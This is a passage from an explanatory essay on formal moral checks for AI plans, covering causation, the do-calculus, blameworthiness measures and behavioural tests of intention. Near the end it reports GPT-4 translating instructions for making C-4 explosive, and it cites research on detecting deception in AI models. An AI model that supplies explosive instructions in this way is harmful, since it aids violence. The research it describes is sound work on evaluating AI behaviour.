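| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Goal not reached | Forbidden | Permitted |

The Asimovian principle works well here because one plan saves everyone. In the ordinary trolley case it forbids every plan, since someone dies either way and a different choice would have prevented that death.

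### Deleting actions and effects

To find out what would have happened without an action, the program replaces it with an empty action and runs the plan again. It also skips any later action that is no longer possible, such as walking through a door the robot never opened.

The do-no-harm principle has to consider what would happen if any combination of the plan's actions were skipped. Skipping only one action at a time would miss some harms. If a poisoner puts two lethal doses in a drink, the victim dies whichever dose we remove, and lives only if we remove both. Comparing the plan only with doing nothing would miss others. Suppose a robot frees a man from a locked room and later locks him in again. He would still have been locked in had the robot done nothing, but he would be free had it skipped only the last step.

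To test whether a harm is a means, the program deletes a single effect and leaves the rest of the action in place, as with "dead on track" in the footbridge model. For plans of several steps, this test also has to try combinations of deletions. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Lighting the room is a means to this goal, but if the program deletes that effect from only one action, the object stays visible because the other action still lights the room. The object becomes invisible only if the program deletes the effect from both actions.

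Lindner and colleagues count a fact as a means if deleting it from at least one subset of the plan's actions would prevent the goal. They consider subsets because always deleting every occurrence of an effect, though less work, fails for a toggle switch. If a plan presses the switch twice, the light ends up as it began. Deleting both presses leaves the light in the same final state, but deleting only one reverses it.

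A plan can pass do-no-harm but fail do-no-instrumental-harm. Lindner and colleagues show this with an abstract example, and the trainee assassin gives a more concrete one. Suppose the trainee wants to inherit the victim's money, and the supervisor will fire only if the trainee does not. Skipping the shot would not save the victim, so do-no-harm permits the shot. If we instead delete only the shot's fatal effect, the trainee has still fired, so the supervisor does nothing and the victim lives. The trainee then inherits nothing, so the death is a means and do-no-instrumental-harm forbids the shot.

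The definition of a means has two gaps that could matter in practice. The first is that the program deletes only the effects of the agent's own actions. Suppose we model the loop case with one variable for the man being hit and dying, and treat the trolley killing him as an outside event. His death saves the five, but in this model it is not an effect of pulling the lever, so the program has nothing to delete and the plan passes. A programmer could fix this by letting the program delete the effects of outside events too.

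Second, the principle considers only harms that remain in the final state. An interrogator could hurt a prisoner to get a password and then treat the injury, and the pain would not count. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when a harm occurs and stays true forever. That works for do-no-harm, but it doesn't help with the means test. The prisoner talked because of the pain itself, so deleting the added fact would not change what the prisoner said.

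### How the cost grows

Trying every combination soon requires a lot of computation. Lindner and colleagues prove how hard it is, in the worst case, to check a given plan under each principle.

| Principle | Complexity | What the program has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Polynomial | Read through the actions once |
| Do no harm, do no instrumental harm, double effect | co-NP-complete | Rule out every combination of deletions |
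| Utilitarian, Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | Search everything else the agent could have done |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For the deontological principle, the work is proportional to the length of the plan.

For a co-NP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof. To show that a plan violates do-no-harm, one only has to name one bad fact and the actions to skip, then run the shortened plan once. Showing that the plan is permissible requires ruling out every such combination. A plan with 20 actions has about a million possible sets of actions to skip, and one with 50 has about a quadrillion. "Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. No known algorithm for such a problem avoids exponential time in the worst case.

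The proof for do-no-harm encodes a logical formula in a plan. Each of the first few actions makes one of the formula's variables true, and skipping that action leaves the variable false. The agent could have avoided the harm exactly if some choice of actions to skip makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard hard problem.

PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory, but they may take exponential time. The utilitarian principle compares the plan with every state the agent could have reached, and 30 yes-or-no variables allow about a billion states. Even a "forbidden" verdict may have no short proof, because reaching a better state could take an enormous number of steps.

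Double effect is easier to check than the utilitarian principle, even though it has five conditions, because checking it doesn't require comparing the plan with the agent's alternatives. Adding a condition that no less harmful plan would achieve the same goal would make double effect as hard to check as the utilitarian principle.

These are worst-case results, and short plans cause no difficulty. A plan with three actions has only eight combinations to test under do-no-harm.

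### Causes and intentions

The Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause adds another search, because the program also has to choose which facts to hold fixed. Checking a given candidate cause, which may consist of several variables, is D₁ᵖ-complete under the 2015 definition, as Woydt and colleagues explain. This means the check combines one NP question with one co-NP question. The NP question is whether some change to the candidate's values, with some facts held fixed, would prevent the outcome. The co-NP question is whether every smaller candidate fails this test.

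In a moral check, the program usually has to determine whether the agent's action is *part* of a cause, which means it must also find the other parts. Halpern reports that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. The program must determine whether there is a set of variables such that all smaller sets fail, so even if it could answer every co-NP question instantly, it might still have to search exponentially many sets.

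A program can compute the degree of blameworthiness, or whether the agent intended the action itself, in time polynomial in the number of situations the agent considers possible and the number of available actions. Testing whether the agent intended an outcome is harder, because it requires finding a minimal set of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason to act. Halpern conjectures that this test is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

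Halpern is also optimistic because an agent's utility usually depends on few outcomes. If no relevant set has more than k members, the test's running time is a polynomial of degree k. With 30 variables, there are about a billion possible sets, but only 4,525 non-empty sets have three or fewer members.

This assumption seems reasonable for a household robot, but some agents have many reasons to act. Consider a bomber who wants 100 people dead and would plant the bomb to kill any one of them. The bomber loses all reason to act only if all 100 deaths are guaranteed anyway, so the minimal set has 100 members. A program limited to sets of three would miss it and conclude that the bomber intended none of the deaths.

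### Finding causes in larger models

Woydt and colleagues reduce the computation needed for an exact search by working backwards. Their program starts by assuming that the outcome does not happen, and uses the equations to compute which combinations of values are compatible with that. It can then test a candidate by looking it up in this set instead of trying each alternative value in turn.

Checking can still take up to 3ᵃ tests, where a is the number of variables that can influence the outcome, because each variable may be part of the candidate cause, held fixed, or neither. In the experiments, the program skipped most candidate sets and was typically more than ten times faster than brute force. It solved all 390 randomly generated test models, which had between 3 and 15 yes-or-no variables, but ran out of memory at 16. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so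 adding memory helps very little.

Other programs are faster because they look for only one cause. That may be enough to explain why a machine failed, but it is less useful for a moral check. If a program identifies faulty brakes as a cause of a death, we still don't know whether the agent's action was also a cause.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exhaustive search with random sampling. In its main example, Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan at a bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit. She would also have been refused as a man with bad credit or as a woman with good credit, so neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause. But if we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check, she would have got the loan as a man, so her gender is an actual cause of the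 refusal.

The method randomly chooses which candidate causes to change and which other facts to hold fixed, then averages the results into a score. In a version where the bank checks the credit of 90 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, Alice's gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. If the method never holds the credit check fixed, her credit scores higher than her gender.

In a benchmark that allowed an hour of computing time for each model size, exact search reached its limit at about 17 variables, while sampling reached its limit at between 73 and 145. Sampling identified causes correctly more than 85 per cent of the time in models of up to about 60 variables. In the worst case, where only a few rare combinations of fixed facts would reveal a cause, sampling can still take as long as an exhaustive search.

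Under a rule against causing harm, missing a cause is a serious error because the program then permits the action. Urbaniak and colleagues see a graded score as an advantage, since someone who drops a match beside a fuel pump seems more responsible for the fire than someone whose match, dropped far away, sets fire to a squirrel that runs to the pumps. But an absolute ban on causing harm makes no such distinction. It requires a yes-or-no verdict, so the programmer would have to decide how improbable a causal chain can be before it stops counting.

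### Several agents acting together

Two agents' plans can each pass a moral check even though their joint plan fails it. When two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, each one's plan satisfies do-no-harm, because the victim would have died even without that shot. If we treat the two shots as a single plan, it violates do-no-harm, because the victim would have lived if neither sniper had fired. A program that checks accomplices should therefore check their joint plan.

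In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) relate this to another way of assigning responsibility, based on whether a group had a strategy to prevent the outcome. They turn a causal model into a tree of possible moves, in which agents move before those their choices influence. If we set aside the requirement that a cause contain nothing superfluous, a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to avoid it, assuming that everyone else follows the model's equations. The two snipers have such a strategy only when they act together. For actual causes that are not but-for causes, the result applies only if we already know which facts to hold fixed.

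Their main example is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant that brakes when the detector signals. Suppose there is an obstacle, the driver is distracted and the detector fails, so the car crashes. Under their equations, the driver could have prevented the crash by braking, the detector by signalling, and the assistant by braking without a signal. The assistant therefore counts as having had a strategy to avoid the crash, although it had no information about the obstacle. Each tree also describes only one context. Kerkhove and colleagues suggest that a version representing what the agents know might handle uncertainty about the context.

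A group that causes a harm can be far more blameworthy than any of its members. Halpern considers fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. If each reasonably expects the others to overfish, holding back alone would almost certainly change nothing, so each has a degree of blameworthiness close to 0. Together they could have saved the stock, so the group's degree is close to 1.

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility that Halpern thinks could help to divide a group's blame among its members, though he says the question needs more research. It gives each member a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other people who would have to act differently before that member's choice made a difference. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch first, so each voter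 has a responsibility of 1/6.

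## Working with uncertain effects and uncertain values

The checks described so far start from known equations. For many actions, nobody knows the equations, and the only evidence about their effects is a record of past cases. A program then has to estimate the effects from this record before it can apply a moral principle.

### A treatment that looks deadly

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. The doctors treat 80 per cent of the severe patients and 20 per cent of the mild ones, with these death rates:

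| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients | 40% | 60% |
| Mild patients | 5% | 10% |
| All patients, as recorded | 33% | 20% |
| All patients, if the doctors treated everyone or nobody | 22.5% | 35% |

The treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. Treated patients still die more often overall, because four-fifths of them were already severely ill. Their recorded death rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33, against 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 for untreated patients. If the doctors treated everyone, half of the treated patients would be severely ill, and the rate would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225. If they treated nobody, the rate would be 0.35.

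The treatment saves 12.5 lives in every 100 patients, but a utilitarian formula that used the recorded rates would forbid it, because those rates make it seem to cause 13 extra deaths in every 100.

### The three rules of the do-calculus

The last row of the table comes from back-door adjustment, a formula we can derive from the do-calculus. The do-calculus needs a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, but it does not need the equations.

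The rules depend on whether observing some variables separates two others, meaning that it blocks every path between them. An observed variable blocks any path through it, unless two of the path's arrows point into that variable. A variable with two of the path's arrows pointing into it blocks the path unless we observe that variable or something it affects.

Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, gives the three rules for any separate sets of variables X, Y, Z and W:

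1. **Ignoring an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z once we delete all arrows into X.
2. **Replacing an intervention with an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W separate Y from Z once we delete all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z.
3. **Ignoring an intervention.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z once we delete all arrows into X, and then all arrows into those members of Z that do not affect W.

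In the hospital, severity S affects both treatment T and death D, and treatment affects death. We want P(d | do(t)), the death rate if the doctors gave everyone treatment t. Ordinary probability theory lets us split it by severity:

P(d | do(t)) = Σₛ P(d | do(t), s) × P(s | do(t))

Rule 3 simplifies the last term. If we delete the arrow into T, the only path between T and S runs through D, where two arrows meet, so P(s | do(t)) = P(s). In other words, treating people does not change how ill they were beforehand. Rule 2 simplifies the other term. If we delete the arrow out of T, the only path from T to D runs back through S, which we have observed, so P(d | do(t), s) = P(d | t, s). The result is back-door adjustment:

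P(d | do(t)) = Σₛ P(d | t, s) × P(s)

Every term on the right can come from the hospital's records.

The derivation depends on the graph, which the records alone do not determine. Suppose the doctors had instead treated half of the patients at random, and the hospital had recorded severity the next day. If the treatment made 80 per cent of patients severely ill, compared with 20 per cent of those left untreated, the records would contain the same figures. The treatment would then kill partly by making patients severely ill, and adjusting for severity would hide the harm. The raw rates of 33 and 20 per cent would be the right ones to compare, and they would show that the treatment increases deaths. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) makes the same point with a table in which one treatment does better in each of two groups but worse overall, so which treatment to prefer depends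 on causal assumptions.

If the hospital never recorded severity, we cannot adjust for it, but we can sometimes use other information instead. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first published in 1994, considers the tobacco industry's suggestion that an unobserved gene causes both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene does not affect tar directly, we can still calculate the effect of smoking. By Rule 2, we can read the effect of smoking on tar directly from the records. Adjusting for smoking gives the effect of tar on cancer, and combining the two effects gives the effect of smoking on cancer.

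Two groups of researchers proved in 2006 that the rules of do-calculus are complete. This means that if the rules cannot remove the do-operator from a question about an intervention's effect, the graph and the observed data do not determine the answer.

### What experiments leave open

A randomized trial avoids the problem of severity because the experimenter decides who gets the treatment. But even a perfect trial may not show whether an agent's act caused a particular death. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) illustrates this with two models. Let X be 1 if the agent acts and Y be 1 if a certain person dies. A fair coin toss determines X, and U is another fair coin that nobody observes. In the first model, Y = U. In the second, Y = X xor U, so the person dies if exactly one of X and U is 1.

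| Hidden coin | Y = U: agent acts | Y = U: agent refrains | Y = X xor U: agent acts | Y = X xor U: agent refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | Lives | Lives | Dies | Lives |
| U = 1 | Dies | Dies | Lives | Dies |

In both models, the person has a 50 per cent chance of dying whether the agent acts or refrains. In the first model, the act never changes whether the person dies, but in the second it always does. If the agent acted and the person died, the person would have died anyway in the first model, but in the second the agent killed them.

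Emadi proves that experiments that set X or Y cannot distinguish the two models, however many are run. With 20 separate pairs of this kind, about a million models would fit the results of every such experiment.

Experiments can therefore establish how many deaths to expect from each option, which is all the utilitarian formula requires. The do-no-harm formula depends on whether the act caused a death, so it always permits acting in the first model and forbids it half the time in the second. The measure of harm from Richens and colleagues also depends on the model. With refraining as the default, acting causes no harm in the first model and an average harm of half a life in the second.

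### Bounds on counterfactual probabilities

Data can still limit the possible answers. The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the act, given that both did occur. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper from 2000, derive the tightest bounds that experiments and records together can place on it. If x is the act, y the outcome, and x′ and y′ their absence, the lower bound is

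[P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y)

or 0 if that is negative. The upper bound is

[P(y′ | do(x′)) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y)

or 1 if that is larger than 1.

We can apply these bounds to the hospital, using the adjusted rates as the experimental rates. In the first case, x is withholding the treatment. In the records, 26.5 per cent of all patients die, and 10 per cent of all patients are untreated and die. If everyone were treated, 22.5 per cent would die. The lower bound is (0.265 − 0.225) / 0.1 = 0.4, so at least 40 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the treatment.

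For treated patients who died, the bounds are 0 and 1, meaning that the treatment may have killed none of them or all of them. Among severe patients, for example, 40 per cent would die if treated and 40 per cent would survive if untreated, and these could be the same people.

*Personalized Decision Making* (2022) divides people into those a treatment helps, those it harms, and those it makes no difference to. In the hospital example, the treatment might save 12.5 per cent of patients and kill none, or it might save 35 per cent and kill 22.5 per cent. A utilitarian would approve of it either way. Someone who believes doctors must not kill some patients to save others would need to know which is true.

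*Causes of Effects* (2021) explains that measuring more about the patients can narrow such bounds, though knowing their severity doesn't narrow them here. The bounds narrow to a single figure if we assume that the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, an example of what Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Exactly 40 per cent of the untreated patients who died would then have lived with the treatment. But a moral check on the treatment is partly meant to find out whether it kills anyone. Tian and Pearl give inequalities that the data must satisfy if the assumption is true, and the hospital's figures satisfy them. The figures are also compatible with a treatment that kills more than a fifth of patients, so satisfying the inequalities is weak evidence for the assumption.

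Courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to something more than doubled the risk of an injury. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious if nothing else affects both the exposure and the injury. In that case, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. If RR is above 2, the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the injury, and this may also be true when RR is lower. A court that applied the rule to the hospital's raw figures would find that untreated patients had only 0.6 times the risk of treated ones, and would wrongly conclude that withholding the treatment was safe.

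### Degree of blameworthiness

Halpern's degree of blameworthiness avoids the question of who caused a death, because it uses only the probability of the outcome under each action. Experiments can supply those probabilities. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, let

δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′)))

This is how much a raises the probability of the outcome compared with a′. If c(a) is the cost of an action, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

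δ × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))] / N

The overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. The modeller chooses N to be larger than the cost of any available action.

In the case of the six people, pulling the lever can help only the sixth. An agent who does nothing raises that person's risk of death by 0.8, from 0.2 to 1. If pulling the lever has a cost of 2, doing nothing has a cost of 0 and N is 10, the degree of blameworthiness for the sixth death is 0.8 × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.64. With N = 4 it is 0.4, and with N = 1,000 it is almost 0.8. Halpern accepts that how much the cost reduces blameworthiness is "somewhat subjective".

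The agent's degree of blameworthiness for the other five deaths is 0, because nothing could have prevented them. The degree for the outcome "somebody dies" is also 0, so anyone using the measure has to describe the outcome carefully. A high degree does not mean that the act was wrong. Under this definition, a bystander who diverts the trolley in the ordinary case is fully blameworthy for the death of the man on the side track, because the definition leaves out the agent's intention and covers only one outcome at a time.

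The result also depends on whose probabilities we use. Suppose that, according to the warning the careless doctor never read, a heart patient has a 30 per cent risk of dying from the drug, and that an equally cheap drug is safe. The doctor estimated the risk at zero, which gives a degree of 0. Halpern would use the probabilities in the warning, which give a degree of 0.3.

It is harder to say what a person should have known when the evidence needs interpretation. Suppose a health official stops the hospital's treatment because of the raw death rates. By the official's own estimate, this lowers the risk of death, so the degree of blameworthiness is 0. By the figures adjusted for severity, it raises the risk from 0.225 to 0.35, so the degree is 0.125 before any reduction for cost. It seems fair to expect a health official to make that adjustment, but less fair to expect it of a patient's relative.

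Halpern defines praise differently, comparing an act only with a default action, such as doing nothing. Otherwise, if Bob could have shot Tom and didn't, the formula would give Bob a degree of praiseworthiness of 1 for Tom's survival, and it would be strange to praise him for that. The degree is also 0 if the agent did not intend the good outcome.

### Killing someone who would have died anyway

A case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt is harder for this measure. Black wants Jones to kill Smith and waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink. If Jones does not, Black will give him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons the drink without prompting, and Smith dies.

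Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the poisoning causes the death because, if we hold fixed that Black did not intervene, Smith would have lived had Jones not poisoned him. But if Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died whatever Jones first chose, so Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0. If Black had only a 30 per cent chance of success, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0.7.

Halpern says that Jones intends the death even when his degree is 0. This does not follow automatically from Halpern's definition of intention. If Jones is certain that Smith will die either way, the death alone gives him no reason to prefer poisoning. He intends the death only if he also has another aim, such as keeping Black out of the matter, and would still have a reason to use the poison unless both results were guaranteed.

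Halpern finds a degree of 0 reasonable and compares Jones to a voter whose candidate the army would install anyway. If the army were certain to succeed, the vote would make no difference, though in practice nobody could be certain of that. Beckers objects that, on this view, if each member of a firing squad is sure that the others will kill the victim, nobody is responsible for the death.

One alternative is to ask whether the agent could have reduced the probability of *causing* the outcome. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed a condition of this kind, and Beckers tests it on a bomb with two switches and three detonators. The first detonator works if only switch 1 is on, the second if only switch 2 is on, and the third whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin in charge of switch 2 thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a colleague will turn on switch 1. Turning on switch 2 raises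 the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1.

Yet turning on switch 2 also lowers the probability that the assassin's choice causes the explosion. If switch 1 is on, the third detonator sets off the bomb, and turning on switch 2 only disables the first. Turning on switch 2 therefore causes the explosion only if switch 1 is off, which has a probability of 0.4. If the assassin leaves switch 2 off, the first detonator works alongside the third whenever switch 1 is on, so leaving it off counts as a cause with a probability of 0.6. An assassin who cared only about not causing the explosion would therefore turn on switch 2, even though this makes the explosion certain.

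Beckers combines the two ideas. An agent is responsible for an outcome if the action caused it, by the CNESS definition, and the agent believed that some alternative met one of these conditions:

1. The alternative made the outcome less likely.
2. The alternative made the outcome exactly as likely, but made it less likely that the agent would cause it.

The assassin is responsible under the first condition. The members of the firing squad are responsible under the second, and so is Jones, because not poisoning Smith would not have counted as a cause of the death.

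The second condition, however, requires an exact tie. Suppose Jones's poison works 99 times in 100, Black would not try again if it failed, and the gun never fails. Poisoning Smith then makes his death slightly less likely than leaving him to Black's plan. Neither condition holds, so under the definition a deliberate poisoner is not responsible for the death. Allowing small differences would avoid this result, but someone would have to decide how small they must be.

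Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times the increase in the probability of causing it, where the modeller chooses the weight α. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim at once, though one always shoots and the other almost never does. The one who always shoots expected to be shooting alone and therefore has the higher degree of responsibility. Beckers cites experiments in which people judged similar cases the same way.

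### Responsibility in groups

Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility does not depend on what anyone expected. It gives each voter in an 11–0 vote a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that voter's own vote could decide the outcome. Chockler and Halpern separately define degree of blame as the average responsibility that an agent could expect beforehand. A voter who thought a 6–5 win and an 11–0 win were equally likely would have a degree of blame of (1 + 1/6) / 2, or about 0.58.

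The measures differ sharply when an agent is certain that the outcome will happen anyway.

| Measure | Jones | One of ten in a firing squad | One voter in an 11–0 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern's degree of blameworthiness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beckers's degree of responsibility | α | α | α |
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | 1 | 1/10 | 1/6 |

Chockler and Halpern's numbers can add up to different totals, such as 1 for the ten shooters and almost 2 for the eleven voters. Their measure gives Jones full responsibility because, if we hold fixed that Black did nothing, Jones's choice matters without any change in anyone else's behaviour.

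None of the measures seems right for the firing squad. Most people would not think a murderer becomes less guilty as more murderers join in, but Chockler and Halpern's number falls with every extra shooter. Their number is more plausible for overfishing, where each boat contributes a small part of the damage. Halpern suggests that people judge a member of a group both as an individual and as part of the group, which would require at least two numbers.

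### Uncertainty about values

There may also be uncertainty about what is good. Lindner and colleagues represent this by assigning probabilities to several causal agency models that give the same facts different values. The belief in an action's permissibility under a given principle is the total probability of the models in which the principle permits the action.

One example is a deliberately silly problem from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. A robot must either kill three people or bake them a cake, and does not know which is right. The cake is worth +1 or −1 and the three deaths are worth +3 or −3, which gives four models. The robot initially gives each model a probability of 0.25.

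It then sees someone praise a cake. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each of the two models in which cake is good rises to 0.4, and that of each of the other two falls to 0.1. Next it sees someone condemn a killing and updates the same way. The model in which cake is good and death is bad ends with a probability of 0.64.

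| Belief in permissibility | At first | After praise for a cake | After condemnation of a killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Utilitarian: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect: bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto: bake | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto: kill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The first observation makes no difference under the utilitarian principle. The deaths count three times as much as the cake, so whether killing is the better option depends only on whether death is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether utilitarians find such information less useful.

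The Pareto figure for killing stays fairly high partly because the robot has no third option. If cake and death are both bad, neither option dominates the other, so the principle permits both. Adding the option of doing nothing would lower the final figure from 0.36 to 0.20.

Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about causes for future work, but the same calculation applies to it. Suppose a program assigns equal probability to Emadi's two coin models. Do-no-harm permits acting in all cases of the first model and half the cases of the second, so the program's degree of belief that acting is permissible is 0.75. The models predict the same results for every experiment that sets X or Y, so no such experiment will change that figure.

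### How much risk of wrongdoing is too much?

Lindner and colleagues do not say how high the belief in permissibility must be before the robot may act. A threshold of 0.95 would forbid both baking and killing under double effect, even after both observations. A threshold of 0.5 would allow the robot to kill three people under any of the principles before seeing any evidence.

The measure ignores how bad a mistake would be, so a 20 per cent chance of wrongly baking a cake counts the same as a 20 per cent chance of wrongly killing three people. One remedy is to use expected value. After the robot has seen only the praise for a cake, both actions have a belief of 0.50 under the utilitarian principle. But the expected value of baking is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the expected value of killing is 0, so a utilitarian robot already has a reason to bake.

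With expected value, a very unlikely model can determine the choice if its values are large enough. If the robot gave a 1 per cent probability to a model in which the deaths were worth +1,000, that model alone would add 10 to the expected value of killing. Expected value also requires a number for how wrong an action is, but the formula for double effect only returns "permitted" or "forbidden".

A limit on the chance of causing harm raises similar questions. A limit of zero would forbid driving and most of medicine. Any higher limit lets an agent divide a dangerous plan into steps that each fall within it. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of killing someone, the plan has about a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one person. The program therefore has to apply the limit to the whole plan.

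A more reasonable rule would tolerate less risk when the possible wrong is more serious and consider whether a safer option is available. Domingo de Santa Teresa's version of double effect already worked roughly like this, requiring a stronger reason when the evil was greater or more certain. HERA's proportion condition adds up values, so it accounts for how great the evil is but not how likely it is. A programmer could multiply each value by its probability, but that would treat a 1 per cent risk of death for each of 100 people as equivalent to one certain death, which many people who accept double effect would reject.

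## Finding intentions in trained AI systems

Checking a plan against double effect requires a list of what the agent intends, or at least its beliefs and preferences. Some older AI programs stored their intentions explicitly, so an investigator could read them in the code. A neural network contains only numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody knows how to read a list of intentions from them. Researchers therefore try to infer a network's intentions from its behavior.

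### Guarantee the outcome and watch

Under the counterfactual definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason to act as it did. Ward and colleagues turn this into a behavioural test. We observe what the system does, guarantee the outcome whatever it does, and let it choose again. If it changes its policy, it "behaviourally intends" the outcome. As before, the set of outcomes we guarantee and the set of contexts in which we guarantee them must be minimal.

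Let Γ(M) be the policy that the system adopts in a causal model M. The test is then

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with the outcome fixed as it would be under Γ(M))

Nobody needs to know the system's utilities to apply it. Ward and colleagues prove that it gives the same answer as their subjective definition under two assumptions:

1. Under every possible intervention, the system adopts a policy with the highest expected utility.
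2. The system keeps its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

The proof starts from the fact that fixing an outcome at the value it already had under the original policy does not change what that policy is worth. If an optimal system then switches, the new policy must be worth at least as much as the old one, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if the agent intends the outcome, some alternative becomes at least as good once the outcome is certain. If the alternative is better, an optimal system switches to it. If the two are tied, the system might not switch, so the proof needs the second assumption. For example, if watering her plants had no downside, Alice might keep watering them out of indifference even when they were sure to grow.

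The first assumption is extremely strong, because "every possible intervention" includes situations unlike anything in training. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the test attributes intention to a very wide range of systems. A thermostat turns off the heating when the room is sure to be warm anyway, so it behaviourally intends a warm room. They think it is more appropriate to speak of intention the more closely a system resembles a utility maximizer. The test also uses the real environment in place of the system's own model of it, so the test can give the wrong answer when the two differ.

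### The coin at the end of the level

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin. The player starts at the left of each level, and the coin is normally at the far right. An agent that intends to get the coin therefore behaves the same way on ordinary levels as one that intends to reach the right-hand end.

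When Ward and colleagues placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained only on ordinary levels, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many different places went to the coin wherever it was, and stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was nearby. By the same test, these agents did intend to get the coin.

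Putting a coin in front of an agent makes the coin easy to get but does not guarantee that the agent will get it. The second kind of agent may therefore have changed its route because the coin had moved, rather than because it no longer had a reason to travel. The change is still good evidence that it was pursuing the coin. For the first kind, Ward and colleagues could not check every set of outcomes that included the coin, so they showed only that the coin by itself was not a sufficient reason for the agent's policy.

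### GPT-4 and the ambulance

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023. They treated the prompt as the environment and counted a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. In one prompt, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided the user was not allergic. By the test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user emergency help.

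In another demonstration, researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana" once. It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first, and moved on once the user had said it. Under the test, the intermediate step therefore counts as intended too.

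The test gave a much stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4" to the same request. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee that the user had the knowledge. Since GPT-4 then refused, the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach the user to make explosives.

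Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named C-4. It would then be like Louis, who ran over a pedestrian without realizing it was his uncle, and the test would be wrong. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they say, it may really have intended to instruct the user.

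I find the second reading less convincing as a defence of the test. A system can knowingly provide dangerous information as a side effect of being helpful, and a change in its priorities does not show otherwise. An intervention is supposed to set one variable and leave the other equations alone. On either reading, the added sentence did more than fix an outcome, because it also gave GPT-4 information about the text's subject and may have changed what it was trying to do.

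It would help to have a control prompt in which the user writes "I don't know how to make C-4". If GPT-4 refused that request too, the mention of the explosive would be the likely reason for both refusals, rather than the user's supposed knowledge. The ambulance result needs a similar control, because an ambulance on its way may also suggest that a professional has taken the symptoms seriously.

### When a prompt changes what a model believes

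Later work suggests that this problem is common. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini models that they were Qwen, a rival model. They found it very difficult to get the models to stop claiming this, and think the prompt had really changed the models' beliefs about their own identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, and neither did the role-playing prompts in MASK, a test of honesty in language models. After one of the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when told it could stop role-playing.

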